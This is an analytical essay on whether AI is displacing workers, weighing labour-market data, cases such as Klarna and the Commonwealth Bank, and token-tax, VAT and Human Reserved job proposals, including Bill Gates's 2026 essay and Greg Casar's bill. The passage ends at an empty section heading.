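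Of the three factors, education makes the largest difference. Holding constant the share of workers with a degree roughly halves the gap, and holding all three factors constant leaves it statistically indistinguishable from zero. One possible explanation is that something other than AI hurt young graduates, such as the disruption of their education during the pandemic. Another is that AI may be best at the written, standardised knowledge that universities teach, in which case holding education constant removes part of AI's own effect. The data are consistent with both explanations. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar gap in occupations where few workers have degrees, so education is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

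The biggest doubt, in my view of the evidence as it stands, concerns whether ADP's clients resemble other employers.

ADP's clients are larger than the average firm and have more staff in occupations exposed to AI. Between 2022 and 2024, the employment gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 percentage points in the ADP sample but 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, where the true figure could be zero. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, trace most of the discrepancy to education, health care and public administration, and part of it to revised population estimates. They call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap.

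Evidence from other research is mixed. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that other researchers found similar effects on the hiring of young people in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. That is rather early for AI to have been the cause, since the technology reached the public at the end of November that year.

Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of about 25,000 workers in 11 AI-exposed occupations in Denmark to official records of pay and hours. They found that chatbots had made no measurable difference to either two years after ChatGPT appeared, and their data ruled out average effects of more than about 1%. Their main results cover people who already had jobs, and the data end in 2024, before AI agents were in wide use. The study is therefore consistent with the Stanford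 finding on experienced workers but provides less evidence about graduates whom firms never hired.

Together, these studies suggest that AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in exposed occupations, but by less than 19% across the whole economy.

### Unemployment and layoffs

A problem of this size would barely show in national figures. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and a little over half of them were in the more exposed occupations. A 19% shortfall among those exposed young workers comes to about 1% of all jobs in the sample.

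The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) put US unemployment at 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier. Payrolls fell by 6,000 from October, after growing by an average of 67,000 a month over the previous year. Analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, according to Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026).

The lower unemployment rate is less encouraging than it looks. It fell because the labour force, which counts people who have a job or are looking for one, shrank by about a million over the year. The number of unemployed people fell by about 913,000 and the number in work by about 123,000. If AI had driven these people out, many should be saying that they have given up because there are no jobs. Only 328,000 said so in November, 120,000 fewer than in October.

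Other details fit poorly with mass displacement. Unemployment among graduates aged 25 and over fell from 2.9% to 2.4% during the year, although graduates tend to hold jobs more exposed to AI. The number of newly unemployed people, those out of work for less than five weeks, fell by 623,000. Finance, which has lost 129,000 jobs since May 2025, may be an exception. Manufacturing gained 117,000 jobs from December 2025, and Rainey notes that investment in AI helped.

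Weak hiring also has causes other than AI. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) linked it to high interest rates and inflation.

Layoff announcements were more mixed. US employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November, 71% more than in October, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*. They announced 692,510 in the first 11 months of the year, 41% fewer than in the same period of 2025. More than half of that drop came from government, where cuts had been exceptionally heavy the year before.

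Employers attributed 28% of November's job cuts to AI and a third to market and economic conditions, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial site's report on the same data, gives 20,992 AI-attributed cuts for November and 142,393 for the year to date, up 160% from a year earlier. So cuts that employers blame on AI are rising quickly while other cuts fall, though the year-to-date AI total is still under 0.1% of employed Americans.

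The monthly figure also varies widely. November's AI count was more than 16 times October's, and Procter & Gamble may account for much of the rise. The consumer goods maker said that month that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, partly through automation. Ohio, where the company is based, had more announced cuts than any other state. These cuts are planned for the next few years, and some will probably come through retirements and resignations.

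Cameron (2026), in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*, reported that economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs expect employers to continue hiring and firing few people through 2027, and AI to displace more people after that. If they are right, the calm figures of 2026 are compatible with Gates's longer-term forecast.

### Customer service

Gates expects customer support jobs to be among the first to disappear. According to SIEPR, young customer service representatives have fared worse than older ones, whose employment at ADP's clients stayed fairly stable or grew.

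If AI were already as cheap and reliable as in the example of the two contractors, experienced staff should be losing their jobs as well. Companies may be keeping people for difficult calls, or long contracts may be delaying the change.

These figures don't show where displaced workers go next, so they can't test Gates's claim that no other industry will take them in.

### Firms that did look back

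Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is already an exception to Gates's prediction that firms will "never look back". In February 2024 it said that its AI assistant was handling two thirds of customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human.

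Klarna kept shrinking even as it hired customer service agents to correct for having gone too far with AI. It recruited the new agents for flexible remote work, and by late 2025 it said its AI assistant was doing the work of 853 agents. Its total workforce had fallen from about 5,500 in 2022 to about 2,900, mostly because it did not replace people who left.

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that a voice bot would replace 45 customer service staff. Their union said calls were increasing and managers were having to answer phones. The bank apologised in August and let the staff keep their jobs. By contrast, Marc Benioff, chief executive of the American software company Salesforce, said in September 2025 that AI agents had helped it cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. Salesforce sells such agents, so Benioff had a reason to advertise the result.

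These cases suggest that firms reverse a decision to replace people because the AI does the job badly, not out of regret. All of them involved AI systems from 2024 and 2025, and later systems make fewer mistakes. Reversals may therefore become rarer, although a firm that dismisses its experienced staff too early will still find them expensive to replace.

### Humanoid robots

Physical work has been harder to automate. In January 2024, Gates wrote in *Why I'm excited about these robots* that many robots still struggled with basic tasks that people do without thinking. He now expects construction and hospitality to shift towards robots by the end of the decade.

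A robot needs to be very reliable to do long jobs. If cleaning a hotel room took 20 steps and a robot did each one correctly 95% of the time, it would finish only 36% of rooms without a mistake. A robot that detects and corrects its errors would do better, but one that needs an employee's help in most rooms saves little labour. On a building site, a mistake could also injure someone.

Price is no longer the main obstacle to using humanoid robots. In 2025 the Chinese company Unitree sold a small humanoid for about $16,000 and announced another for $5,900, and the Norwegian-American company 1X took orders for a household robot at $20,000. Spread over three years, a $20,000 robot costs about $6,700 a year before power and repairs, far less than an employee. But the cheapest models are mainly for research and demonstrations, and 1X planned to have human operators remotely guide its robot through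 chores it had not yet learned.

Robot deployments have been small and narrow. Figure, a Californian company, said in November 2025 that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina over about 1,250 hours of running time. That is roughly 72 parts an hour, which is a useful pace, but the robots were doing only one task.

The research firm Omdia estimated worldwide shipments of humanoid robots at about 13,000 in 2025. Shipments would have to grow about 2.4-fold every year to reach a million a year by 2030. Construction, leisure and hospitality together employ about 25 million people in the United States, so a million robots sent there would equal only 4% of that workforce.

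Robots could still compete for some of this work by 2030, such as carrying materials or moving laundry, and AI has recently improved faster than most forecasters expected. But robots seem unlikely to replace these workers on a large scale by then, because factories would have to build the machines and employers would have to trust them around guests and other workers. The job figures show no sign of such replacement yet. In November 2026, US construction gained 8,000 jobs and leisure and hospitality lost 31,000, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics classed both as little changed.

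## How a token tax would work

Two months before Gates spoke to The Observer, members of Congress introduced a bill to tax AI use, although AI had eliminated few jobs by late 2026. The bill's starting rates are 2% and 3%. At such rates, a token tax would raise a few billion dollars a year from current AI sales and would rarely affect whether a firm keeps an employee. Much higher rates might do so more often, but they would also give firms a strong reason to avoid the tax.

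### From Amodei's 3% to a bill in Congress

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, brought the idea into public debate on 28 May 2025. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he suggested that the government could collect about 3% of what AI companies earn from the use of their models, to be "redistributed in some way". He acknowledged that this was against his economic interest. The article calls this a "token tax", but Amodei was describing a tax on sales, which a government could collect without counting tokens.

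Axios added that the tax could raise trillions of dollars if AI advanced as fast as Amodei expected. At 3%, that would take a long time, because raising $1 trillion in one year would require AI companies to have sales of about $33 trillion, roughly the current annual output of the whole US economy. A year later Amodei was less specific. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* reports that he suggested paying for a universal basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax.

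Other proposals followed in 2026. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, proposed a 10% surcharge on what customers pay for tokens. The AI Daily Brief compared the surcharge to employers' payroll tax. In *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, Weinberg argued for putting the money in a "lockbox" and deciding later how to spend it. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) describes two more plans, a charge per token from the investor Mark Cuban and a token tax in the Michigan politician Mallory McMorrow's worker-protection plan.

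Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, turned the idea into a bill, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which he introduced in the House on 6 August with Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs. The bill went to the Education and Workforce Committee and the Ways and Means Committee, and has not become law. The revenue would pay for a new Work Protection Administration, which would fund jobs in areas such as housing and child care.

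Under the bill, an AI company would pay either 2% of the fair market value of the tokens it processes each year or 3% of its annual revenue from AI services, whichever is larger, according to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by a policy-tracking service. That revenue includes certain dealings with related companies. Both rates would rise if unemployment went above 5%, on a measure that also counts people who have stopped looking for work because they think there are no jobs. That measure was about 4.2% in November 2026, so the starting rates would apply.

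Casar told The New York Times, in an interview reproduced in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*, that the double calculation would stop companies from escaping the tax by redefining a token. In practice, most companies would pay on revenue, because 3% of sales is more than 2% of the tokens' value when a company sells all its tokens at the market price. The token calculation would determine the tax only if the tokens were worth more than one and a half times the sales, as they might be for a company with many free users. A company with $10 billion of sales and $20 billion worth of tokens would owe $400 million on its tokens instead of $300 million on its revenue.

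Other politicians proposed different taxes on the industry. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, wanted a tax based partly on data centres' energy use, and that Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, proposed a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give the public shares in them. By October, Ramzanali (2026) had collected many more ideas in *34 Ways to Tax AI*. A tax also has a better chance in Congress than most AI regulation because, as Faivre and Cen (2026) point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, a procedure called budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass tax measures by a simple majority.

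### Korinek and Lockwood would exempt businesses

The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood have worked out in most detail how governments could raise money if AI did most of the work. About three quarters of US federal revenue now comes from taxes on labour. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, show how that source would shrink. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, give their formula for the most that labour taxes could raise as a share of national output:

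(1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε × (1 − α))

Here α is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, and ε measures how much people cut back their work when taxes on it rise. If ε is 0.5, the ceiling is 46% of output when capital receives 40% of income, 18% when it receives 80%, and under 5% when it receives 95%.

Korinek and Lockwood divide the change into two stages. In the first, AI displaces much human labour, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. The government should then rely mainly on taxing consumption. A constant tax on spending has the same effect as a tax on wages plus a one-time levy on existing wealth. For example, a 25% tax on spending is equivalent to a 20% tax on both. A shareholder who lives off AI profits therefore pays when spending them, although one who spends only a small part of a fortune pays very little.

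A token tax can serve as a consumption tax if it applies only to final users. In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) would tax consumer chatbots but exempt AI that firms use to produce other things, for the same efficiency reasons usually given against taxing machines. They also oppose taxing computing power at this stage, comparing it to taxing steel during the industrial revolution.

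Exempting businesses is close to the opposite of what Gates wants. The exemption would cover an AI agent that replaces a paralegal or a call-centre worker, while a student who paid for an AI tutor would owe the tax. Korinek and Lockwood were mainly asking how to raise revenue, and their advice on that is sound. They also discuss an argument for taxing business use, from work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz. If compensating displaced workers is costly, a tax on technology that replaces labour can push firms towards tools that make workers more productive. The tax stops helping once labour has lost most of its value, so the best argument for Gates's version applies to the next few years and would weaken if his forecast came true.

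In the second, hypothetical stage, AI systems produce most of the economy's value and use much of it themselves, for instance to build more data centres and power plants. Human consumption may then be too small a tax base, so Korinek and Lockwood would tax the capital of such systems directly. In a simple version of their model, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, or about 4%. Korinek holds an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, though the company had no say in the analysis.

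### Tokens, sales, computing power or profit

A token is a poor unit to tax, though a fixed charge per token looks simple because AI companies already keep count. The number of tokens in a sentence depends on its language and on the tokenizer, the software that splits text into pieces. If a company switched to a tokenizer that made pieces twice as long, its tax would halve for the same text. Many models also generate hidden reasoning before they answer, and outsiders cannot count those tokens.

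Irwin and colleagues, who support a token tax, propose checking token counts in three steps. First, the cloud company that runs the model would try to verify the counts from outside. If that failed, the government would charge a standard amount based on average use of that type of model. As a last resort, auditors would inspect how the model generated its text. They admit that nobody has yet worked out how to do the first two steps, so for now only the audits, the most intrusive step, would work.

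A tax set as a percentage of sales avoids most of this trouble, because auditors can examine invoices, but somebody must decide which sales count. If a company adds an AI assistant to a $30 office software subscription, somebody must decide how much of the $30 pays for AI. Free chatbots supported by advertising would go untaxed unless the government put a value on their tokens, as in Casar's bill.

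A tax on computing power would also reach free services and models that a company runs for itself. It could be based on electricity use, since data centres are large and have electricity meters. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that Representative Andrea Salinas introduced a bill to charge large data centres one cent per kilowatt-hour, and estimated that it would raise $1.76 billion a year. Faivre and Cen report that Virginia lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. But data centres also store photographs and run bank accounts, and separating that work from AI is hard.

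Irwin and colleagues prefer taxing tokens to taxing computing power, partly because, they argue, a token tax would stay the same if a model became twice as efficient. This is true of a fixed charge per token, but they propose a percentage of the price, so the tax would fall if the provider passed on its savings through lower prices.

Many economists would rather tax profit. Governments can take a large share of unusually high profits without discouraging investment, because the investment would still be worth making. But Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. In *Tax AI to Create Jobs*, Casar (2026) argues that a tax on AI use would work even if employers laid off workers before AI companies made a profit.

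The AI companies' suppliers and partners make money, though. Ramzanali cites research showing that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. For some of that amount, immediate expensing only postpones the tax. Even so, ending a fraction of these breaks could raise more money than a 3% tax on AI sales would.

### Who pays, and which uses are exempt

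The tax is easiest to collect from AI companies, since there are few of them and they already bill their customers. Casar wants providers to owe the tax, with a higher rate on AI used by big corporations. But providers would not necessarily bear the cost. Those with loyal customers can raise their prices, while those with cheaper rivals may have to accept lower profits.

A tax on every sale can also fall on the same AI work more than once. Suppose a model company sells $100 of tokens to a software firm, which builds them into a $300 service for lawyers. A 3% tax on both sales raises $12, but it would raise only $9 if one company made both the model and the service. That favors large companies that do both. A value-added tax (VAT), which most rich countries other than the United States have, avoids this by letting each business claim back the tax on its purchases.

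Gates wants to exempt medicine and education from the tax. The simplest way is to exempt hospitals and schools as customers, as many US states let schools and charities buy goods without sales tax. But the exemption would then cover AI that replaces a hospital's billing clerks as well as AI that reads its scans. Exempting particular uses would be more precise, but someone would have to classify the requests, and a hospital's requests may contain patient records. Casar's bill excludes some research and nonprofit uses.

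### In-house, downloadable and foreign models

If the tax applied only to AI that firms buy, some would run their own to avoid it. Faivre and Cen suggest adding a tax on data centres, or keeping the rate so low that few companies would bother.

Developers of open-weight models let anyone download them, so a bank can run one on its own computers without building a model from scratch or paying for tokens. According to Representative Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), a company deploying such a model would owe the tax if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. The tax authority would therefore have to establish why the company installed it. That is fairly easy after layoffs, but much harder when a growing firm hires fewer people than it otherwise would have.

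The government would also need to price tokens that nobody sells, and could use what cloud companies charge to run the same open-weight model. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips to identify who runs such models. The register would cover data centres but not laptops running small models.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* recounts an objection from Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, that a domestic tax would make untaxed foreign models more attractive and require surveillance to enforce. Taxing AI where the customer is would partly solve the first problem. Governments outside the United States already collect consumption taxes from foreign sellers of digital services. Under such a tax, an American firm that bought tokens from a Chinese provider would owe the same percentage as one that bought them from Anthropic. If the provider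 refused to collect the tax, the government could require the American firm to pay it directly.

Smaller countries could do the same to American companies, but they would risk retaliation. Irwin and colleagues note that the United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed the digital services of its technology companies. They think a group of countries acting together would be harder to intimidate.

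### One AI agent and one $40,000 job

Suppose an AI agent takes over all the work of an employee who earns $40,000 a year, using 2 billion tokens at an average price of $2 per million. The tokens would cost $4,000, and a 3% tax on them would be $120. The employer paid $3,060 in payroll tax on the employee.

Taxing the two "equally" could mean charging the same rate or collecting the same amount. If the government charged 7.65% on both the wage and the AI bill, it would collect $306 from the agent. The tax would no longer favour either, but the government would still lose $2,754. To collect the full $3,060, it would have to charge about 77% of the AI bill, or $1.53 per million tokens. Weinberg's 10% rate is close to the employer's payroll tax rate, but it would raise only $400 here.

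Even with the 77% tax, the firm would save money by replacing the employee. The employee costs $43,060, including the employer's payroll tax, and the agent would cost $7,060, including the token tax. The token tax would have to reach $39,060, nearly ten times the price of the tokens, to remove the firm's financial reason to switch.

The tax rate needed is lower for a more expensive agent. The agent described earlier, at $112.50 a day, would cost about $28,100 over 250 working days. An 11% tax on that amount would match the employer's payroll tax, and a 53% tax would make the agent cost as much as the employee. A token tax therefore protects jobs less as AI gets cheaper.

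The next table shows what happens if the price of the $4,000 agent's tokens halves while the agent uses the same number. Before the price falls, each version of the tax raises $120, and the provider spends $2,000 on computing and makes $2,000 in profit. The price may fall because the model needs half as much computing, or because competition forces the provider to give up its profit.

| Version of the tax | Tax if the model needs half the computing | Tax if competition cuts the price |
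|---|---|---|
| 3% of sales | $60 | $60 |
| 6 cents per million tokens | $120 | $120 |
| 6% of what the provider spends on computing | $60 | $120 |
| 6% of the provider's profit | $60 | $0 |

Only the fixed charge per token raises the same amount in both cases, but it rises from 3% to 6% of the price. A larger charge of $1.53 per million tokens would be 77% of a $2 price and 153% of a $1 price. For a model that costs seven cents per million tokens, it would be about 22 times the price and would end many cheap and useful applications. A government could keep adjusting the charge, but it would need to track the prices of hundreds of models.

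Firms usually buy more when prices fall. If the agent used twice as many tokens after the price halved, the 3% tax would be back at $120 and the fixed charge would rise to $240.

### How much it would raise

Current AI sales are large for a young industry but small compared with the US wage bill. Anthropic was on course in August for annual revenue of $65 billion, according to Kahn (2026). The table applies several tax rates to that figure and to an assumed $200 billion of taxable sales. It then compares the revenue from the $200 billion in sales with the $1.8 trillion in payroll taxes that the Congressional Budget Office expects for 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*.

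| Tax rate | Anthropic's $65 billion | Assumed sales of $200 billion | Second sum as a share of payroll taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $1.95 billion | $6 billion | 0.3% |
| 10% | $6.5 billion | $20 billion | 1.1% |
| 77% | $50 billion | $154 billion | 8.6% |

These figures assume that the tax doesn't reduce sales. That is reasonable at 3% but clearly wrong at 77%, when many customers would use less AI or run their own models. The figures also include sales to customers abroad, which a tax based on the customer's location wouldn't cover, and the business sales that Korinek and Lockwood would exempt.

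A 3% tax on the larger base would provide roughly $900 a year for each unemployed American. Leddy quotes Patel and Gordon of the Brookings Institution, who think an AI tax would do far less than its supporters hope. They would rather reform capital taxation in general.

The estimate could soon be out of date, because AI sales are growing fast. If they reached $2 trillion, a 3% tax would raise $60 billion. Casar's rates would also rise with unemployment, so revenue would grow when people needed help most. That is an advantage over a fixed rate, provided firms don't respond by moving their AI use to where the tax doesn't apply.

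### Etzioni's objections

In his August reply to Gates in GeekWire, Oren Etzioni accepts the robot tax but would drop the token tax. He compares taxing tokens to taxing keystrokes, since both measure effort rather than job displacement. He argues that a class learning calculus with an AI tutor uses tokens all the time, while a model that replaces a 40-person customer centre might use relatively few.

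The company replacing 40 employees would probably pay much more token tax than the school. Suppose each employee took 50 calls a day for 250 days, and the AI gives ten replies per call. At 1.65 cents a reply, as in the earlier customer service example, the AI costs $82,500 a year. If 30 pupils each get a reply every minute for 180 hours, their AI tutor costs about $5,300. A 3% tax would take roughly $2,500 from the company and $160 from the school. These numbers are guesses, but they suggest that replacing 40 full-time people usually takes a lot of tokens.

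Etzioni is right that the number of tokens is a poor measure of the work's value. A token from an advanced model may help design a drug, while one from a cheap model may help complete a joke. A percentage tax partly addresses this, since customers generally pay more for better models. But it would apply in the same way whether the AI helped a worker or replaced one.

Supporters can reply that payroll tax doesn't distinguish between helping workers and replacing them either. A hospital pays it on an assistant who makes a nurse more productive, and this isn't usually seen as a flaw. If the aim is to treat people and machines alike, the government doesn't need to know whether an AI system displaced anybody. This argument supports a rate near the 7.65% employers pay in payroll tax, but not a much higher rate meant to discourage displacement, because that would also penalise helpful uses.

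His second objection is that prices fall too fast. He cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the cost of performance at the level of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to seven cents in October 2024. A 3% tax would have fallen from 60 cents to about a fifth of a cent. But as prices fell, customers moved to better models and gave them longer tasks, which is how Anthropic's revenue could reach tens of billions of dollars. Falling prices therefore need not reduce total tax revenue, though they do reduce the tax collected for each job replaced.

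Etzioni's third objection, that governments can't collect the tax, is the strongest. AI models now run on laptops and phones, and on servers in countries that would not adopt the tax. He warns that each dollar of tax would make Chinese models look cheaper. Taxing by the customer's location would help governments tax foreign services, but it would not cover a downloaded Chinese model running inside an American company.

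Firms would have more reason to avoid the tax at a higher rate. At 3%, a company with 1,000 agents like the one in the $4,000 example would save $120,000 a year in tax by moving them to its own computers, which would barely cover the engineers needed to run them. At 77%, it would save $3.06 million. A low rate would therefore probably lose little revenue to avoidance, but it would have almost no effect on hiring.

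Casar welcomes some slowing of AI adoption, which he calls "a feature as much as a bug". He also dismisses the argument about competition with China as a race to the bottom. Etzioni would instead tax labour and capital the same way and spend the proceeds on retraining and on topping up the pay of people who move to worse-paid jobs. His plan avoids counting tokens, but to put an employee and an AI service on equal terms, Congress would have to cut payroll tax or find some way to tax the service.

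### Measuring a "unit of labour"

Gates described to Ezra Klein a unit of labour that would be taxed alike for people and machines. The tax would depend on the work done, so it would not fall with token prices. To apply it, a government would have to measure that work.

One method is to base the tax on output. If an employee on $40,000 answers 12,500 calls a year, the employer's payroll tax comes to about 24 cents a call. An employer that used AI to answer the same calls would owe the same 24 cents for each, which is more than the 16.5 cents that the tokens cost. The 40-person centre would owe $122,400 a year instead of the $2,500 that a 3% token tax would raise.

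Calls are unusually easy to count. A paralegal's or an engineer's output varies too much to measure in a standard unit, and companies could alter the count by splitting or merging tasks. Officials would also have to choose which employee to use as the standard. If people with AI tools learned to answer twice as many calls, the tax on each call should halve, but it would stay the same until someone noticed and changed the rule.

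Another method is to estimate how long a person would have needed for the same task. This gives absurd results for work that nobody would have paid a person to do. A spreadsheet can do calculations that would once have taken a clerk weeks in a second, and taxing those weeks would make ordinary software unaffordable. The same problem arises when an AI system checks every line of a company's accounts, where people used to check a sample.

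A government could avoid these estimates by charging an employer for each job it eliminates. Ramzanali lists a layoff tax and a surcharge for displaced workers among his 34 options. The government would take the wage from the employer's old payroll records, so it would not need to value the machine's work. But such a tax would miss jobs that firms never advertise, and it could make firms more reluctant to hire.

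The most practical common unit is money. A VAT taxes a firm's sales minus its purchases from other firms, with no deduction for wages. Suppose a firm sells $100,000 of services and its only cost is one employee paid $40,000. Its taxable value is $100,000. If it replaces the employee with $4,000 of tokens, its taxable value falls to $96,000, and the AI provider is taxed on the other $4,000. The government collects the same VAT either way, without deciding what counts as AI or whether anyone lost a job.

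A VAT would not remove the payroll tax on employees, so Congress would have to use some of the revenue to cut it. A VAT could raise much more than a token tax. American households spend more than $20 trillion a year, and a 1.5% VAT on $12 trillion of that would raise $180 billion, enough to cut payroll taxes by a tenth. But retired and unemployed people would pay for part of the cut, which makes a VAT harder for a politician to propose than a tax on AI companies.

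## Gates's August 2026 essay and the replies to it

In an essay of nearly 6,000 words published on 26 August 2026, Gates proposed a tax on AI use, new public institutions to manage AI, and "Human Reserved" jobs, which society would keep for people even when machines could do them. Critics mostly attacked the tax and his forecast of job losses. Human Reserved is a more radical idea than the tax, because it could keep far more people in work than a low tax would, at a far higher cost.

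### From optimism to alarm

Gates used to be fairly calm about AI. In May 2023 he opposed a call to pause advanced AI research, citing what "bad guys" could do with the technology, as Bove (2023) reported in *Bill Gates opposes Elon Musk’s call to pause new A.I. research*. Two months later, Pringle (2023), in *Bill Gates likens the rise of A.I. to nuclear weapons*, quoted him as saying the outlook was "not as grim as some people think".

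Gates was still hopeful in his annual letter of 9 January 2026, which Pringle (2026) reprinted in *Read Bill Gates’s 2026 annual letter in full*. He called it "Optimism with Footnotes", and one of his caveats was that AI would help bad actors and disrupt the job market. He was unsure how bad the disruption would be. He called the effects "hard to model", noted that cheaper programming could increase demand for software, and thought AI was "not quite there yet" in phone support. He also suggested that society might shorten the working week or decide not to use AI in some areas.

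By August he sounded much surer, writing that "many jobs will disappear forever" and that customer support jobs would be among the first to go. According to Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition*, he saw "a very high chance of a net negative outcome" on the current course. He also wrote that he would probably support a credible plan to slow AI down worldwide, though he did not expect one. This is only a partial reversal, since a plan that bound everyone would also hold back the "bad guys" he worried about in 2023.

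Gates explained the change to The New York Times. Weise reports in *Bill Gates warns AI Is more dangerous than big tech will admit* that advances in technology have stunned Gates three times. The first was in 1980, when he saw a graphical user interface, and the second was in 2022, when OpenAI's leaders showed him what became ChatGPT. The third was in 2026, when he looked closely at Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and concluded that it was "in a meaningful sense" better than he was. His judgment is good evidence about programming, the subject he knows best, but weaker evidence about nursing or bricklaying. His other reason for the change was the industry's disregard for its own warning signs.

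Gates kept giving interviews through the autumn. *As AI execs worry publicly, Bill Gates would like a word* (Detrow, Ryan and Jarenwattananon, 2026) presented his NPR interview of 15 September, and he appeared on CBS on 21 September. He called the idea that the industry could regulate itself "insane" in The Ezra Klein Show's *Bill Gates’s Blunt Warning on A.I* (2026), released on 29 September. On CNN on 11 October, he admitted that reserving jobs for people "may sound bizarre" but predicted that "we will get there", according to The Sentinel's *Bill Gates Urges Society to Decide on AI Taxation* (2026).

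### Why he thinks earlier transitions mislead

Gates argues that earlier machines took over particular kinds of work but left the thinking to people. When tractors replaced farm workers, the workers' children and grandchildren could find jobs in offices. AI can do the thinking too, so it may also take many of the new jobs that a growing economy creates. Without intervention, Gates expects "far fewer" new jobs than the total number of jobs today, Axios reports.

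He also expects the change to come faster than the move from farms to offices, which took generations. He thinks AI could transform law, medicine, software and manufacturing within about a decade. One of his reasons, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Bill Gates' Take on Jobs and AI* (2026), is that people need little training to use AI because it runs on devices they already own and responds to ordinary language. Price competition would then speed up adoption, in what he calls a "vicious cycle", according to HRD's *Bill Gates calls for human-reserved jobs as AI reshapes work*.

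In *High tech leader demands restraints on AI*, an abridged reprint of the essay, Gates compares the job losses he expects from AI with those of the Great Depression. US unemployment was about 25% in 1933 and fell once demand and investment recovered. He thinks that AI may not push unemployment that high, but that the lost jobs would not return when the economy next improves.

The argument is stronger as a forecast about wages than about the number of jobs. Gates gives the example of a $20-an-hour worker who loses a job to a $10-an-hour robot. If both do equally good work, the employer would take the worker back at $10. If the robot's cost then fell to $5, the worker could compete only by accepting less than the federal minimum wage of $7.25. There might still be plenty of work that people could do, but not at a wage that they could live on or that an employer could legally pay.

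Gates describes two risks besides the one to jobs. The first is that AI will help criminals and governments do harm, and that AI systems will eventually do harm themselves. The second is that AI could stunt children's development and replace human relationships. Gates was a socially awkward child and doubts he would have worked at making friends if he had had an AI companion that never got angry. He also cites a preliminary survey that linked heavy AI use to weaker critical thinking, though the link may exist because people who dislike thinking hard use AI more.

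Gates wants national bodies that can coordinate AI policy across departments such as labour, education, tax and defence. He also wants an international organisation modelled on nuclear inspections, aviation rules and the treaties that protect the ozone layer, and says the United States and China will have to cooperate. Gizmodo reports that he does not want AI companies to "lead the charge". He would leave the planning to a democratic process that includes elected officials, teachers, health workers and community leaders.

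### Human Reserved jobs

Gates's idea of Human Reserved came partly from the professional carers who looked after his father, who died of Alzheimer's disease in 2020. Gates called something in their care "irreplaceably human". He compared reserved jobs to nature reserves, where people could build roads and buildings but choose not to.

Redmond Channel Partner contrasts reserving jobs for people with keeping a "human in the loop", which usually means having a person check an AI system because it makes mistakes. That reason for employing people weakens as AI improves, but Gates's reasons for reserving a job would still apply even if a machine did it better.

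Axios reports that jobs could be reserved for people permanently or temporarily. Gates suggested childcare and jury service as work that people are clearly better suited to do, and in the essay he argued that a robot should never tell a patient about an incurable disease. Temporary protection would help workers who cannot realistically change careers, such as factory workers in their fifties. He would also phase AI into some occupations over years or decades.

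Jury service is a good example of work that should stay human, because a verdict from fellow citizens has an authority that a more accurate machine's verdict might lack. But reserving it for people would hardly help employment, since jurors usually serve for days or weeks and US federal courts pay them $50 a day. Childcare does provide a living, though a poor one. Median pay in the United States was about $15 an hour in 2024.

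Temporary protection would be hard to design. A 55-year-old builder would need it for 12 years to reach the full US pension age of 67. If the government protected the whole occupation, young people would keep entering it, so some builders would always be too old to retrain when the protection was due to end. A temporary robot tax has the same problem. If the government protected only current workers, firms could stop hiring young people, the group AI has probably hurt most so far.

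In education and mental health care, Gates would keep a person in charge and let that person use AI. Many jobs could still disappear. If AI let one teacher teach 60 pupils instead of 30, a school could halve its teaching staff and still have a person in charge of every class. A rule meant to protect employment would also have to set staffing levels, as US states already do for nurseries.

Countries would probably reserve different jobs for humans. Gates wrote that some might insist on human carers for the elderly, while Japan, which is short of young workers, might welcome a robot (quoted in The National, 2026).

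### Why 40% is an extreme figure

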